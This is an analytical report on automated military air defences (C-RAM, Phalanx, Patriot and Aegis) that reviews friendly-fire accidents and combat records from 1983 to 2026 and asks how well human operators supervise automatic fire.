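Public accounts differ on how much a person does to confirm a threat. Defence Blog, citing a statement by the defence company Northrop Grumman, reports that the command software senses, confirms, tracks and engages the threat. According to RTX, the infrared camera also helps to identify and confirm incoming threats on land. Both accounts could be true if the software makes the first check and an operator uses the camera to make a second. Watts points out that researchers generally cannot tell from open sources whether an operator authorised a particular strike. He recommends that Britain follow the example of the United States, which explained the operators' role in C-RAM at United Nations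 talks.

The software also warns people in the area where the rocket or shell is likely to land. They can take cover whether or not the gun fires, and a false warning does much less harm than firing the gun by mistake.

Bullets that miss at sea usually fall into the water, but a base has soldiers on it and often a town nearby. C-RAM therefore fires explosive shells that self-destruct when their tracer, the burning compound that makes them visible, runs out. This keeps live shells from landing on people, although fragments still fall.

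A base also has friendly helicopters and transport aircraft overhead. According to Defence Blog, the command software was originally built to direct defences against piloted aircraft, so the Army already had a basis for tracking them. Commanders can further reduce the danger by assigning aircraft routes that avoid the guns, or by stopping flights during an attack. As on a ship, they have to do much of this work before anything is in the air.

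Drones repeatedly attacked American diplomatic posts in Iraq in 2026, as the United States and Iran exchanged strikes. On 21 July, air defences at the US consulate in Erbil shot down four drones, according to a local security source in Xinhua's *4 drones shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026). Earlier that day the city's airport had briefly suspended flights because of the attacks. The suspension would also have kept airliners away from any defensive fire.

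According to Vetogate's *العراق* (2026), the US embassy in Baghdad reported on 27 October that it had foiled a two-drone attack on the Green Zone, the fortified district where the embassy stands. *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad* (Mahmoud, 2026), published a few hours earlier, mentioned only one drone.

None of these reports names the weapon that brought the drones down, so they are not firm evidence that C-RAM was involved. They do show that the bases and embassies C-RAM was built to protect now face drones, which are harder to confirm as targets than mortar bombs. A drone can turn and flies at about the speed of a helicopter, so an operator has to rely much more on the camera and on knowing which friendly aircraft are nearby.

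## What has Phalanx done in combat and in accidents?

A ship's Phalanx first shot down a hostile missile in January 2024, about 44 years after the gun entered service. By then two people had died in exercises in which the gun had destroyed its target, and a Japanese destroyer had mistakenly shot down an American aircraft with it. In the deadliest missile attack on a ship that carried Phalanx, the gun did not fire. Naval Gazing counts only a handful of missile attacks on ships with Phalanx, which is why much of the evidence about the gun's mistakes comes from exercises and maintenance.

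### USS Antrim, 1983

On 10 February 1983 the frigate USS Antrim fired her Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the American East Coast. It is unclear whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode, but the crew wanted it to fire either way. The gun hit the drone at close range, and the wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship. The drone's remaining fuel started a fire on board, and a civilian instructor died.

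Suppose a drone is flying at 250 m/s, 15 m above the water, when the gun destroys it. Ignoring air resistance, the wreck travels about 440 m in the roughly 1.7 seconds it takes to fall into the sea. If the drone is destroyed closer to the ship than that, the wreck can hit the ship directly. If it is destroyed a little further out, the wreck meets the water at about four degrees, which is shallow enough for it to skip off the surface.

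The target had been chosen correctly. According to Naval Gazing, the US Navy developed short-range missiles to intercept attackers further from the ship because of the danger from wreckage, which increases with the incoming missile's speed. In the late 1990s, these missiles looked likely to replace Phalanx completely. The Navy kept the gun because suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, and Phalanx proved well suited to stopping boats.

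### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions against shipping in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. At 21:05 an Iraqi Mirage fighter turned towards the Stark from about 60 km away. Two minutes later it launched the first of two Exocet missiles from about 42 km.

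Accounts differ on which mode the gun was in. The U.S. Navy's investigation found that it was in standby. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, it was off until about a minute before the first missile hit, when the tactical action officer put it in standby. The Los Angeles Times reported that the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the press it was in manual and that he had no time to switch it to automatic. The Navy's version is probably the most reliable, because its investigators cross-examined the officers involved. The gun would not have fired by itself in any of these settings.

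The crew did little to make up for this. The technician who operated the gun had left the combat information centre on personal business, and nobody was at the weapons control officer's position when the attack began. The tactical action officer assumed that the Iraqi pilot would fly past. An operator at the equipment that detects hostile radars had turned off its audible missile warning. He later said it went off too easily and distracted him. The Stark never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

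The first missile broke up inside the ship without exploding and spilled burning fuel. The second hit almost the same place about 25 seconds later and exploded. Thirty-seven sailors died and 21 were wounded, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)*.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the ship's weapons and sensors could have defended her if the crew had used them properly. He blamed the captain, Brindel, for letting the crew's readiness deteriorate. The Navy let Brindel and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, resign without facing courts-martial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel disputed the finding in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but mainly blamed the ship's radars and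 electronics, which he said "did not function as advertised."

There was probably enough time to use the gun. A missile flying at 300 m/s is 18 km away a minute before impact, and Phalanx starts tracking at roughly 8 km, so the gun would have had its normal time to respond if the officer had chosen automatic instead of standby at that moment. When the first missile hit, the second was still about 7.5 km away.

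It is less certain that the gun would have hit anything. It stood near the stern and could not turn to within about 30 degrees of the bow on either side. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, at the edge of the gun's arc, so the captain would have needed to turn the ship to the right to give it a clear shot. The gun was also overdue for a calibration firing. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it began to search for targets even in standby, but there is no indication that it detected the missiles.

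Three days earlier, the crew of the USS Coontz had been more alert when an Iraqi Mirage approached. When it came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed their chaff. The Mirage never turned towards the ship.

The U.S. Naval Institute's article is more sympathetic to the Stark's officers than Sharp was. It argues that commanders in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and political incidents, such as shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft, and that these worries discouraged a quick response. Naval Gazing likewise attributes the standby setting to fear that the gun would fire at the wrong target, though that fear doesn't explain why nobody was at the gun's controls.

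### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, 1989

On 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso and the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima were taking part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. El Paso's Phalanx hit a drone. As the drone fell towards the sea, the computer still treated it as a threat, and the gun fired again. Bullets struck the Iwo Jima's bridge, killing Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the ship's 32-year-old navigator, and injuring another sailor.

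The gun was probably in automatic mode, since nobody had reason to order a second burst at a drone that was already falling. The first news coverage did not mention the second burst. *From a contemporary news report* (1989), a newspaper article from two days after the accident, reports the Navy's statement that "unidentified objects" from El Paso's Phalanx had hit the two men. It dates the accident to Wednesday, which was 11 October. Later accounts that date it to 13 October may be giving the newspaper's date by mistake.

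Because the ceasefire test relies on speed and radar echo, a drone that has just lost a wing can still count as a live target until it hits the water. A fall from 100 m takes about 4.5 seconds, which would have left an operator who saw what was happening hardly any time to stop the gun.

The second burst was also more dangerous to other ships than the first because the gun had to point lower to follow the falling target toward the sea. A bullet fired at 10 degrees above the horizontal is about 170 m up after travelling 1 km, well above any ship. One fired at one degree never rises more than about 19 m above the gun, which is roughly the height of a large ship's bridge.

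Better rules for recognising a wreck would have helped, and so would a wider safety zone. The exercise needed a wider zone anyway, because most of the rounds in a burst miss.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. Missouri launched radar-reflecting chaff, and Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at it. Some of the bullets passed through the chaff and reached the battleship.

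Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four bullets hit the ship, according to GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a Pentagon inquiry into troops' exposure to depleted uranium. Most had lost their energy and only dented the metal, but one went through a thin wall and crossed a guest cabin. GulfLINK reports no casualties, but Naval Gazing reports that one man was slightly hurt.

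Accounts also disagree about when this happened. GulfLINK places the burst during a real attack. At 04:52 that morning an Iraqi battery launched two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. One fell into the sea soon after launch, and the other flew towards Missouri at 605 knots (about 310 m/s) until the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*. (A Navy summary published by GulfLINK has the first missile falling between Missouri and Jarrett.)

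TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* instead places the burst during a false alarm that afternoon. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well on shore. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched chaff, which came down between the battleship and Jarrett. Naval Gazing also separates the two events, relying on Paul Stilwell, who wrote the most detailed account of the incident.

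The accident more likely happened in the afternoon. TWZ identifies the ship that raised the alarm and the cause of the mistake, and notes that Gloucester had left by then. The Navy's short history of Jarrett describes the morning attack in some detail, including the chaff that Jarrett and a helicopter launched, but does not mention any bullets hitting Missouri. That would make sense if the accident happened hours later, although an official history might also leave out an embarrassing episode.

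During the morning attack, Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, but the guns did not fire. The missile crossed close behind the ship, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. Naval Gazing reports that a later analysis found one of the guns had been tracking the missile and would have fired if it had posed a threat. If that is right, the gun's target tests correctly rejected a missile that was going to miss. A few hours later, another Phalanx's tests wrongly accepted a cloud of metal strips as a target.

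It is puzzling that chaff passed the tests, because a chaff cloud drifts with the wind, perhaps at 10 m/s, and the lower speed limit should have excluded it. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* reports that the gun "allegedly" engaged chaff.

But the alternatives are less plausible. If the gun had aimed at Missouri herself, nearly the whole burst should have hit, because a typical bullet spread of 1.2 mils would have been only about 6 m wide at 5 km, and the ship was about 270 m long. The executive officer estimated only four hits. The gun was more likely following chaff and had measured its speed wrongly, perhaps as the cloud burst open or as the radar's lock jumped from one cloud to another.

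The official account is consistent with a fault but does not identify one. GulfLINK's report states that the gun "malfunctioned", while an earlier version, GulfLINK's *TAB H*, uses the vaguer phrase "experienced an anomaly". The investigators were trying to find out who might have inhaled uranium dust, and they relied partly on one officer's memory, so their wording is weak evidence about the gun. According to TWZ, the Navy's statement, released six and a half months after the war, described the damage to Missouri as superficial.

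Missouri launched chaff and Jarrett had its gun in automatic mode because both crews expected a missile. Both were standard defences, but the danger came from using them together with a friendly ship in the line of fire.

### USS Lake Erie, 1994

On 5 May 1994, the cruiser USS Lake Erie was berthed in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. Sailors were testing the firing circuit of its Phalanx during routine maintenance when the gun fired two depleted uranium rounds over land. The Navy believes the rounds fell in an undeveloped mountain area near the town of Aiea. Nobody reported any injuries or damage.

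Military investigators found that the crew had not properly carried out the inspections required before and after firing. Two rounds had stayed in the mechanism that feeds the gun, and nobody had noticed them. A test of the firing circuit sends the signal to fire whether or not there is a target, so the gun's mode and target tests were irrelevant, and the only real protection is to make sure the gun is empty.

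### JDS Yūgiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996 an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise in the Pacific. Yūgiri's gunnery officer ordered the Phalanx to fire, and it shot down the aircraft instead of the target. The pilot, Lieutenant Commander William Royster, and the bombardier-navigator, Lieutenant Keith Douglas, both survived without serious injuries, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

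Some accounts emphasise that the radar tracked the aircraft instead of the target it was towing. The radar either locked onto the aircraft from the start or found the target first and then followed the tow cable up to the aircraft, as the radar aboard the USS Halsey Powell had begun to do in 1967. The investigation focused on the officer's error, concluding that he gave the order before the aircraft had left the gun's engagement envelope, the region within which the gun can hit a target.

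Naval Gazing reports both errors, and they are connected. An aircraft and the target behind it fly at the same speed on the same course, so the tests for speed and direction cannot tell them apart. But the aircraft reaches the ship first, and once it has passed, it is moving away and no longer counts as a threat. If the aircraft is flying at 150 m/s with the target 3 km behind it, there are 20 seconds in which only the target is approaching the ship. The officer fired before this interval, the only time when the gun's own rules would have protected the aircraft.

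The early order was the mistake the crew could most easily have avoided, but it would have done no harm if the radar had been following the target. The officer evidently meant to fire at the target, but the gun was going to fire at whatever its radar was tracking. Phalanx did not get its infrared camera until 1999, and a person's approval is a weaker safeguard if the person can't see which object the machine has selected.

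### USS Gravely and the 2026 war with Iran

Phalanx had its first confirmed success at sea on 30 January 2024, in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking merchant and naval ships there since the previous autumn. A Houthi missile came within a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, a senior defence official confirmed to Ziezulewicz (2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). There were no reports of damage or injuries.

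The official declined to explain why the ship had used the gun when it carried missiles that could have reached the target much further away. The ship may have fired some of them and missed, or its crew may have detected the incoming missile late. The official rejected the suggestion that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

Ziezulewicz does not report the gun's mode. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers a nautical mile in about six seconds, so automatic mode seems more likely, although a ready operator could still have given the command in time. The distance is also vague, but the missile was probably much closer than a nautical mile when it broke up, because at that range the gun would need many hundreds of bullets for each hit on a small missile.

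No earlier attack had tested the gun in this way. The destroyers USS Mason and USS Nitze came under missile fire off Yemen in 2016, but according to Naval Gazing, none of the missiles got close enough for the ships' Phalanxes to fire.

The war with Iran in 2026 exposed American ships to many more attacks. Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, reports that USS Spruance, which returned to San Diego on 13 November after a 12-month deployment, shot down 12 drones and four cruise missiles. Bahtic does not name the weapons the crew used, and Phalanx is a last resort, so none of these 16 kills should be credited to it on this evidence. Four cruise missiles are still a lot for one ship, and if any of them came as close as the one that threatened Gravely, the Navy's detailed records would be valuable evidence of how well the gun works.

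### What caused the failures

The table sorts the failures by cause. Gravely does not appear because her gun did what its crew needed.

| Case | Mode | Main cause | What else contributed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antrim, 1983 | Unclear | Wreckage from a correctly chosen target | Drone destroyed very close to the ship | One death and a fire |
| Stark, 1987 | Standby, according to the Navy | Failure to activate the gun | Empty posts; missiles at the edge of the gun's arc | 37 deaths from the Iraqi missiles |
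| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Probably automatic | Wrong object met the target tests (a falling drone) | Fire passed beyond the target | One death, one injury |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | Wrong object met the target tests (chaff) | Fire passed beyond the target | Slight damage, perhaps one slight injury |
| Lake Erie, 1994 | Maintenance test | Maintenance error | None known | None reported |
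| Yūgiri, 1996 | Fired on a person's order | Order given too early | Radar tracked the wrong object | One aircraft lost |

The radar followed the wrong object in three of the six cases, and in one of those a person gave the order to fire. Manual mode would therefore have reduced the risk without removing it. It would probably have prevented the Jarrett accident, since an operator would have had to approve firing towards a battleship. It might also have saved Kirtley, because the gun would have needed a new command to fire the second burst.

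But it would not have helped the Stark unless someone had been at the panel. Her crew had guarded against a wrongful firing so thoroughly that the gun could not respond to a real attack. Far more people died after that one failure to activate the gun than in all the wrongful firings combined, but this doesn't prove that ships should use automatic mode more often. Nobody knows whether the gun would have stopped either missile, and a crew that left it in automatic throughout a patrol in the busy Gulf might have shot down an airliner carrying many more people than the Stark lost.

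The cases also aren't enough to establish how often automatic mode goes wrong, because that requires knowing how long the guns have spent in it. Jarrett's is the only clear example of a wrongful automatic firing in a war zone. One error in a combined 10,000 hours of automatic mode in such places would suggest an error rate a hundred times higher than one error in a million hours.

Even with a precise count of hours, the estimated rate would be very uncertain. With only one event, the usual statistical method gives a 95 percent confidence range of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number, a roughly 220-fold spread. The evidence for the gun's effectiveness in combat at sea is just as thin. Its success in the one known attempt is encouraging, but a gun that works only one time in twenty could also succeed on its first try.

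For the same reason, the table can't show whether automatic mode is more dangerous than manual. Crews may use one mode much more than the other, and most of the accidents happened in exercises, where the gun fires often and friendly ships and aircraft are deliberately close. All six cases also predate the 1999 version with its camera, so they are weaker evidence about the guns now in service. The list is probably incomplete, because the public may never hear about a burst fired at the wrong object if it falls into empty sea and injures nobody.

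## What do Patriot and Aegis show about people supervising automated fire?

Phalanx has fired at the wrong object too few times to show how well people supervise an automatic weapon. Patriot and Aegis, two larger American air-defence systems, have killed more people by mistake, and investigators have studied those cases closely. Patriot is an Army system that launches missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis, the combat system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radars to its missiles and guns, and DOT&E lists Phalanx as one of its components. Both systems can fire without a person's command, but in most of the cases below a person gave the order.

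### How Patriot's automatic mode became normal

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer classifies and ranks targets, and a person authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches missiles unless someone stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and a failure to fire could have led to the destruction of a city. Patriot operates in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft, where the computer is much more likely to misclassify something. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they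 handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The automatic mode also gives operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to work through every step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. It then shortened operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper but couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

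By 2002 the official advice had reversed. Army guidance from that year made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

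Inquiries found failures on both sides, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. The Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. The British board of inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, because they covered missile types from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. Phalanx's target tests have a similar weakness.

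The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, which is longer than a Phalanx operator usually gets. But the crew needed information that the computer had not already used. The computer had used both the flight path and the lack of a friendly reply in its classification, so checking them again would have led to the same answer.

Hawley blames the Army's use of automatic mode for both 2003 shootdowns, but Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. Hawley says the second shootdown was automatic, so the target a person confirmed was presumably the Tornado.

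After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They told batteries to leave the computer in automatic but put their launchers in standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard failed on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but because the computer was in automatic, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

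There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the end of its flight, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and guided the interceptor into it, killing the pilot. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. F-16 pilots face a milder version of this problem, because the same button releases a bomb in one mode and fires a missile in another.

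An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had enough information to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His argument is better, because an order to get ready should not also be an order to fire, and punishing one officer does not prevent the next from making the same mistake.

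In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board traced the accidents to a series of human and machine failures, and criticized Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. It also counted a third incident, in which an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

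As an immediate remedy, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the theatre, required them to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

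Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent. He describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although the computer had classified the Tornado as another kind of missile. With so few engagements, the underlying share is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent.

A computer that hardly ever makes a mistake could still produce a figure like this. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties in the war, while Iraq launched only a small number of missiles. Suppose that the computer misclassified one friendly sortie in 20,000 and recognised nine real missiles:

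false alarms = 40,000 ÷ 20,000 = 2

share of alarms that are false = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

On these assumptions, the computer correctly classifies 99.995 percent of friendly sorties, but almost one alarm in five is false. Many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the real error rate was probably higher, but the pattern would be the same. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare mistakes make up a large part of the alarms.

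Watching the computer handle hundreds of friendly aircraft correctly gives an operator good reason to think it reliable, but little basis for judging how far to trust an alarm. In a short war, the first false alarm a crew sees may lead to someone's death.

### What supervision demands

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between failing to act because the machine gave no alert and acting on the machine's wrong advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on wrong advice.

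Hawley became involved in the aftermath through an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. Vane asked how to make people vigilant at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect operators to be as vigilant as they need to be. People are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing unusual happens, and the effort is tiring and stressful. Automation can make this harder by giving operators less to do but more status indicators to watch. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and have to work out what has been happening before they can act sensibly, as the crew was trying to do during Vane's minute of panic.

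Supervisors also need more expertise than people tend to assume. They have to understand how the computer classifies tracks to recognise when it is likely to misclassify one. But they get less practice because the computer performs most of the tasks. Simulators can replace some of that practice, but the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are also the hardest to train for.

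The Army's training before 2003 did little to build this expertise. It focused on certifying soldiers to join a crew, and the Army's board later criticised it for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Operators who have practised only fixed responses tend to fail in the same unusual cases as the computer. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

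His account should be read with some caution, because it is partly about him being right when others were not. He reports that a specialist on the Army's investigation told him the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened". The Army board's criticism of the training is better evidence, because it came from the organisation at fault.

After 2003, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, put similar incidents into the training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script, so training on past incidents evidently had not prepared them for different ones.

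Better training may not be enough. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, and that it may be unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This makes the choice of when to use automatic mode more important. Hawley still supports using it against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm people trying to approve every shot. He objects to using it in mixed airspace, where the crew must catch errors that are hard for them to see.

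### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi attack on the USS Stark had killed 37 sailors the year before.

The airliner was climbing after take-off, and the ship's Aegis system recorded the climb correctly. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them, and the captain ordered missiles fired. People, not the computer, decided to fire, and the recorded climb should have made them doubt that decision.

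Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which is probably too strong. By their own description, Aegis assigns identities such as friend, unknown or hostile, and does so automatically only if the crew has switched on that function. The airliner was sending a type of code that civil aircraft use, but military aircraft can send such codes too, so someone still had to combine the code with the climb, the route and the airline timetable to identify the aircraft as civilian.

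The sailors seem to have misread or misreported the aircraft's climb while expecting an attack. The American pilot at Tarnak Farm made a similar mistake, with no computer involved, when he took an infantry exercise for anti-aircraft fire. Kahn and colleagues also present the sailors' case as one of bias against automation, but it would be that only if the sailors had seen that the aircraft was climbing and rejected the reading.

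### Did the Army and Navy use similar machines differently?

CSET's study compares the Army and the Navy because Patriot and Aegis can automate much the same steps. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on.

| What the computer does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks an object and leaves a person to identify it | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Assigns an identity, such as friend or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
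| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires at threats unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement |

Aegis has two other doctrines. One sends an electronic friend-or-foe query to aircraft within a chosen area. The other, called Drop-Track, clears the display of tracks that look like errors, such as echoes from the weather. Both affect what the crew sees before it decides whether to fire, though neither fires anything itself.

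Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army biased its Patriot operators towards trusting the machine, while the Navy biased its Aegis crews towards human judgement. The Army made automatic engagement the default, trained operators by drill, and remembered Patriot's success in 1991. The Navy assigned several qualified people to identify each aircraft, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. It also warned them in its training manual that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty.

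The evidence about the Army is fairly strong, because the 2002 guidance came before the accidents and later reviews criticised both the procedures and the training. The Army's history supports the argument better than the comparison with the Navy does. Its guidance forbade automatic mode in 1984 but made it the default by 2002, although both modes had existed from the start. The upgrades that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles partly explain this change, but they gave no reason to trust the computer more about aircraft.

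The case about the Navy is weaker. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained that crew, and it may reflect lessons from the accident. The passage that Kahn and colleagues quote is also less cautious than they suggest. Under it, sailors should send aircraft to look at a contact that gives no friendly reply, but if time is short and there is still no correct reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy," which makes a faulty friend-or-foe system very dangerous.

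The two services also had different missions. Patriot crews had to defend against ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time for discussion, whereas a cruiser has a room full of people and often more warning. Some of the difference in practice may therefore come from the mission rather than the organisation's attitude to machines. As with Phalanx, there are too few accidents to tell which approach fails more often.

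Training and defaults affect how people use an automated weapon. The claim that the Navy had taught its crews to distrust their automated weapons became harder to defend the month after the study appeared, when a Navy cruiser shot down a friendly jet.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, who had been attacking the carrier's group that night. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile struck.

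The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet it was aimed at, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports instead that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. Both could be true if the ship cut off the missile's guidance at the last moment, but the jet's crew thought they had narrowly escaped.

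Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the timing from the Navy's investigation. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising that watch, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Much of the trouble began earlier. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its crew did not understand when or how the jets would return. As the jets came back, the sailors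 in the combat information centre were changing shifts, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

The ship's friend-or-foe system was also failing, and its link for sharing tracks with other units had repeatedly dropped out. The jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew concluded that they were missiles. TWZ reports that the sailors on duty did not know the friend-or-foe system was down.

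The missing replies were much weaker evidence than the crew believed. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often an enemy gives no reply than a friend does:

strength = chance of no reply from a missile ÷ chance of no reply from a friendly jet

A missile never replies to an identification query. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working system gets a reply from 98 percent of friendly jets. A missile is then 50 times as likely to be silent as a friendly jet, so silence is strong evidence that the contact is hostile. If the system is down half the time, about 51 percent of friendly jets appear silent, and a missile is only about twice as likely to be silent. If the system is down completely, every contact appears silent, and silence doesn't help the crew tell the two apart. The crew therefore needs to know when the equipment has failed.

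The investigators blamed the captain most heavily. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted others in the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), omits the technology and lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough.

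The summary leaves out an important cause, the friend-or-foe problem, which the Navy later found on many other ships. TWZ reports that the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the accident. Better teamwork might still have prevented the shots, since somebody might have known where the jets were, but the sailors were working from false information.

Gettysburg's captain ordered the firing, so it was not automatic. Automation contributed by giving the crew incomplete information that they took to be complete. Gettysburg's crew trusted their screens too much, whereas the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust theirs more. Telling sailors to be more sceptical of computers would have helped on Gettysburg and perhaps made things worse on the Vincennes. Sailors need to know which readings are reliable at that moment, and Gettysburg's crew did not know this.

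### Other recent cases

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, and both missed. The German defence ministry said that the crew could not identify the drone as friendly and learned only afterwards that it was not hostile. There is no public evidence that the ship fired automatically. The case looks more like a failure to share information between allies, since the drone's operators knew it was American.

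The 2026 war with Iran has brought more friendly-fire losses but few findings about them. On the night of 1 March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely.

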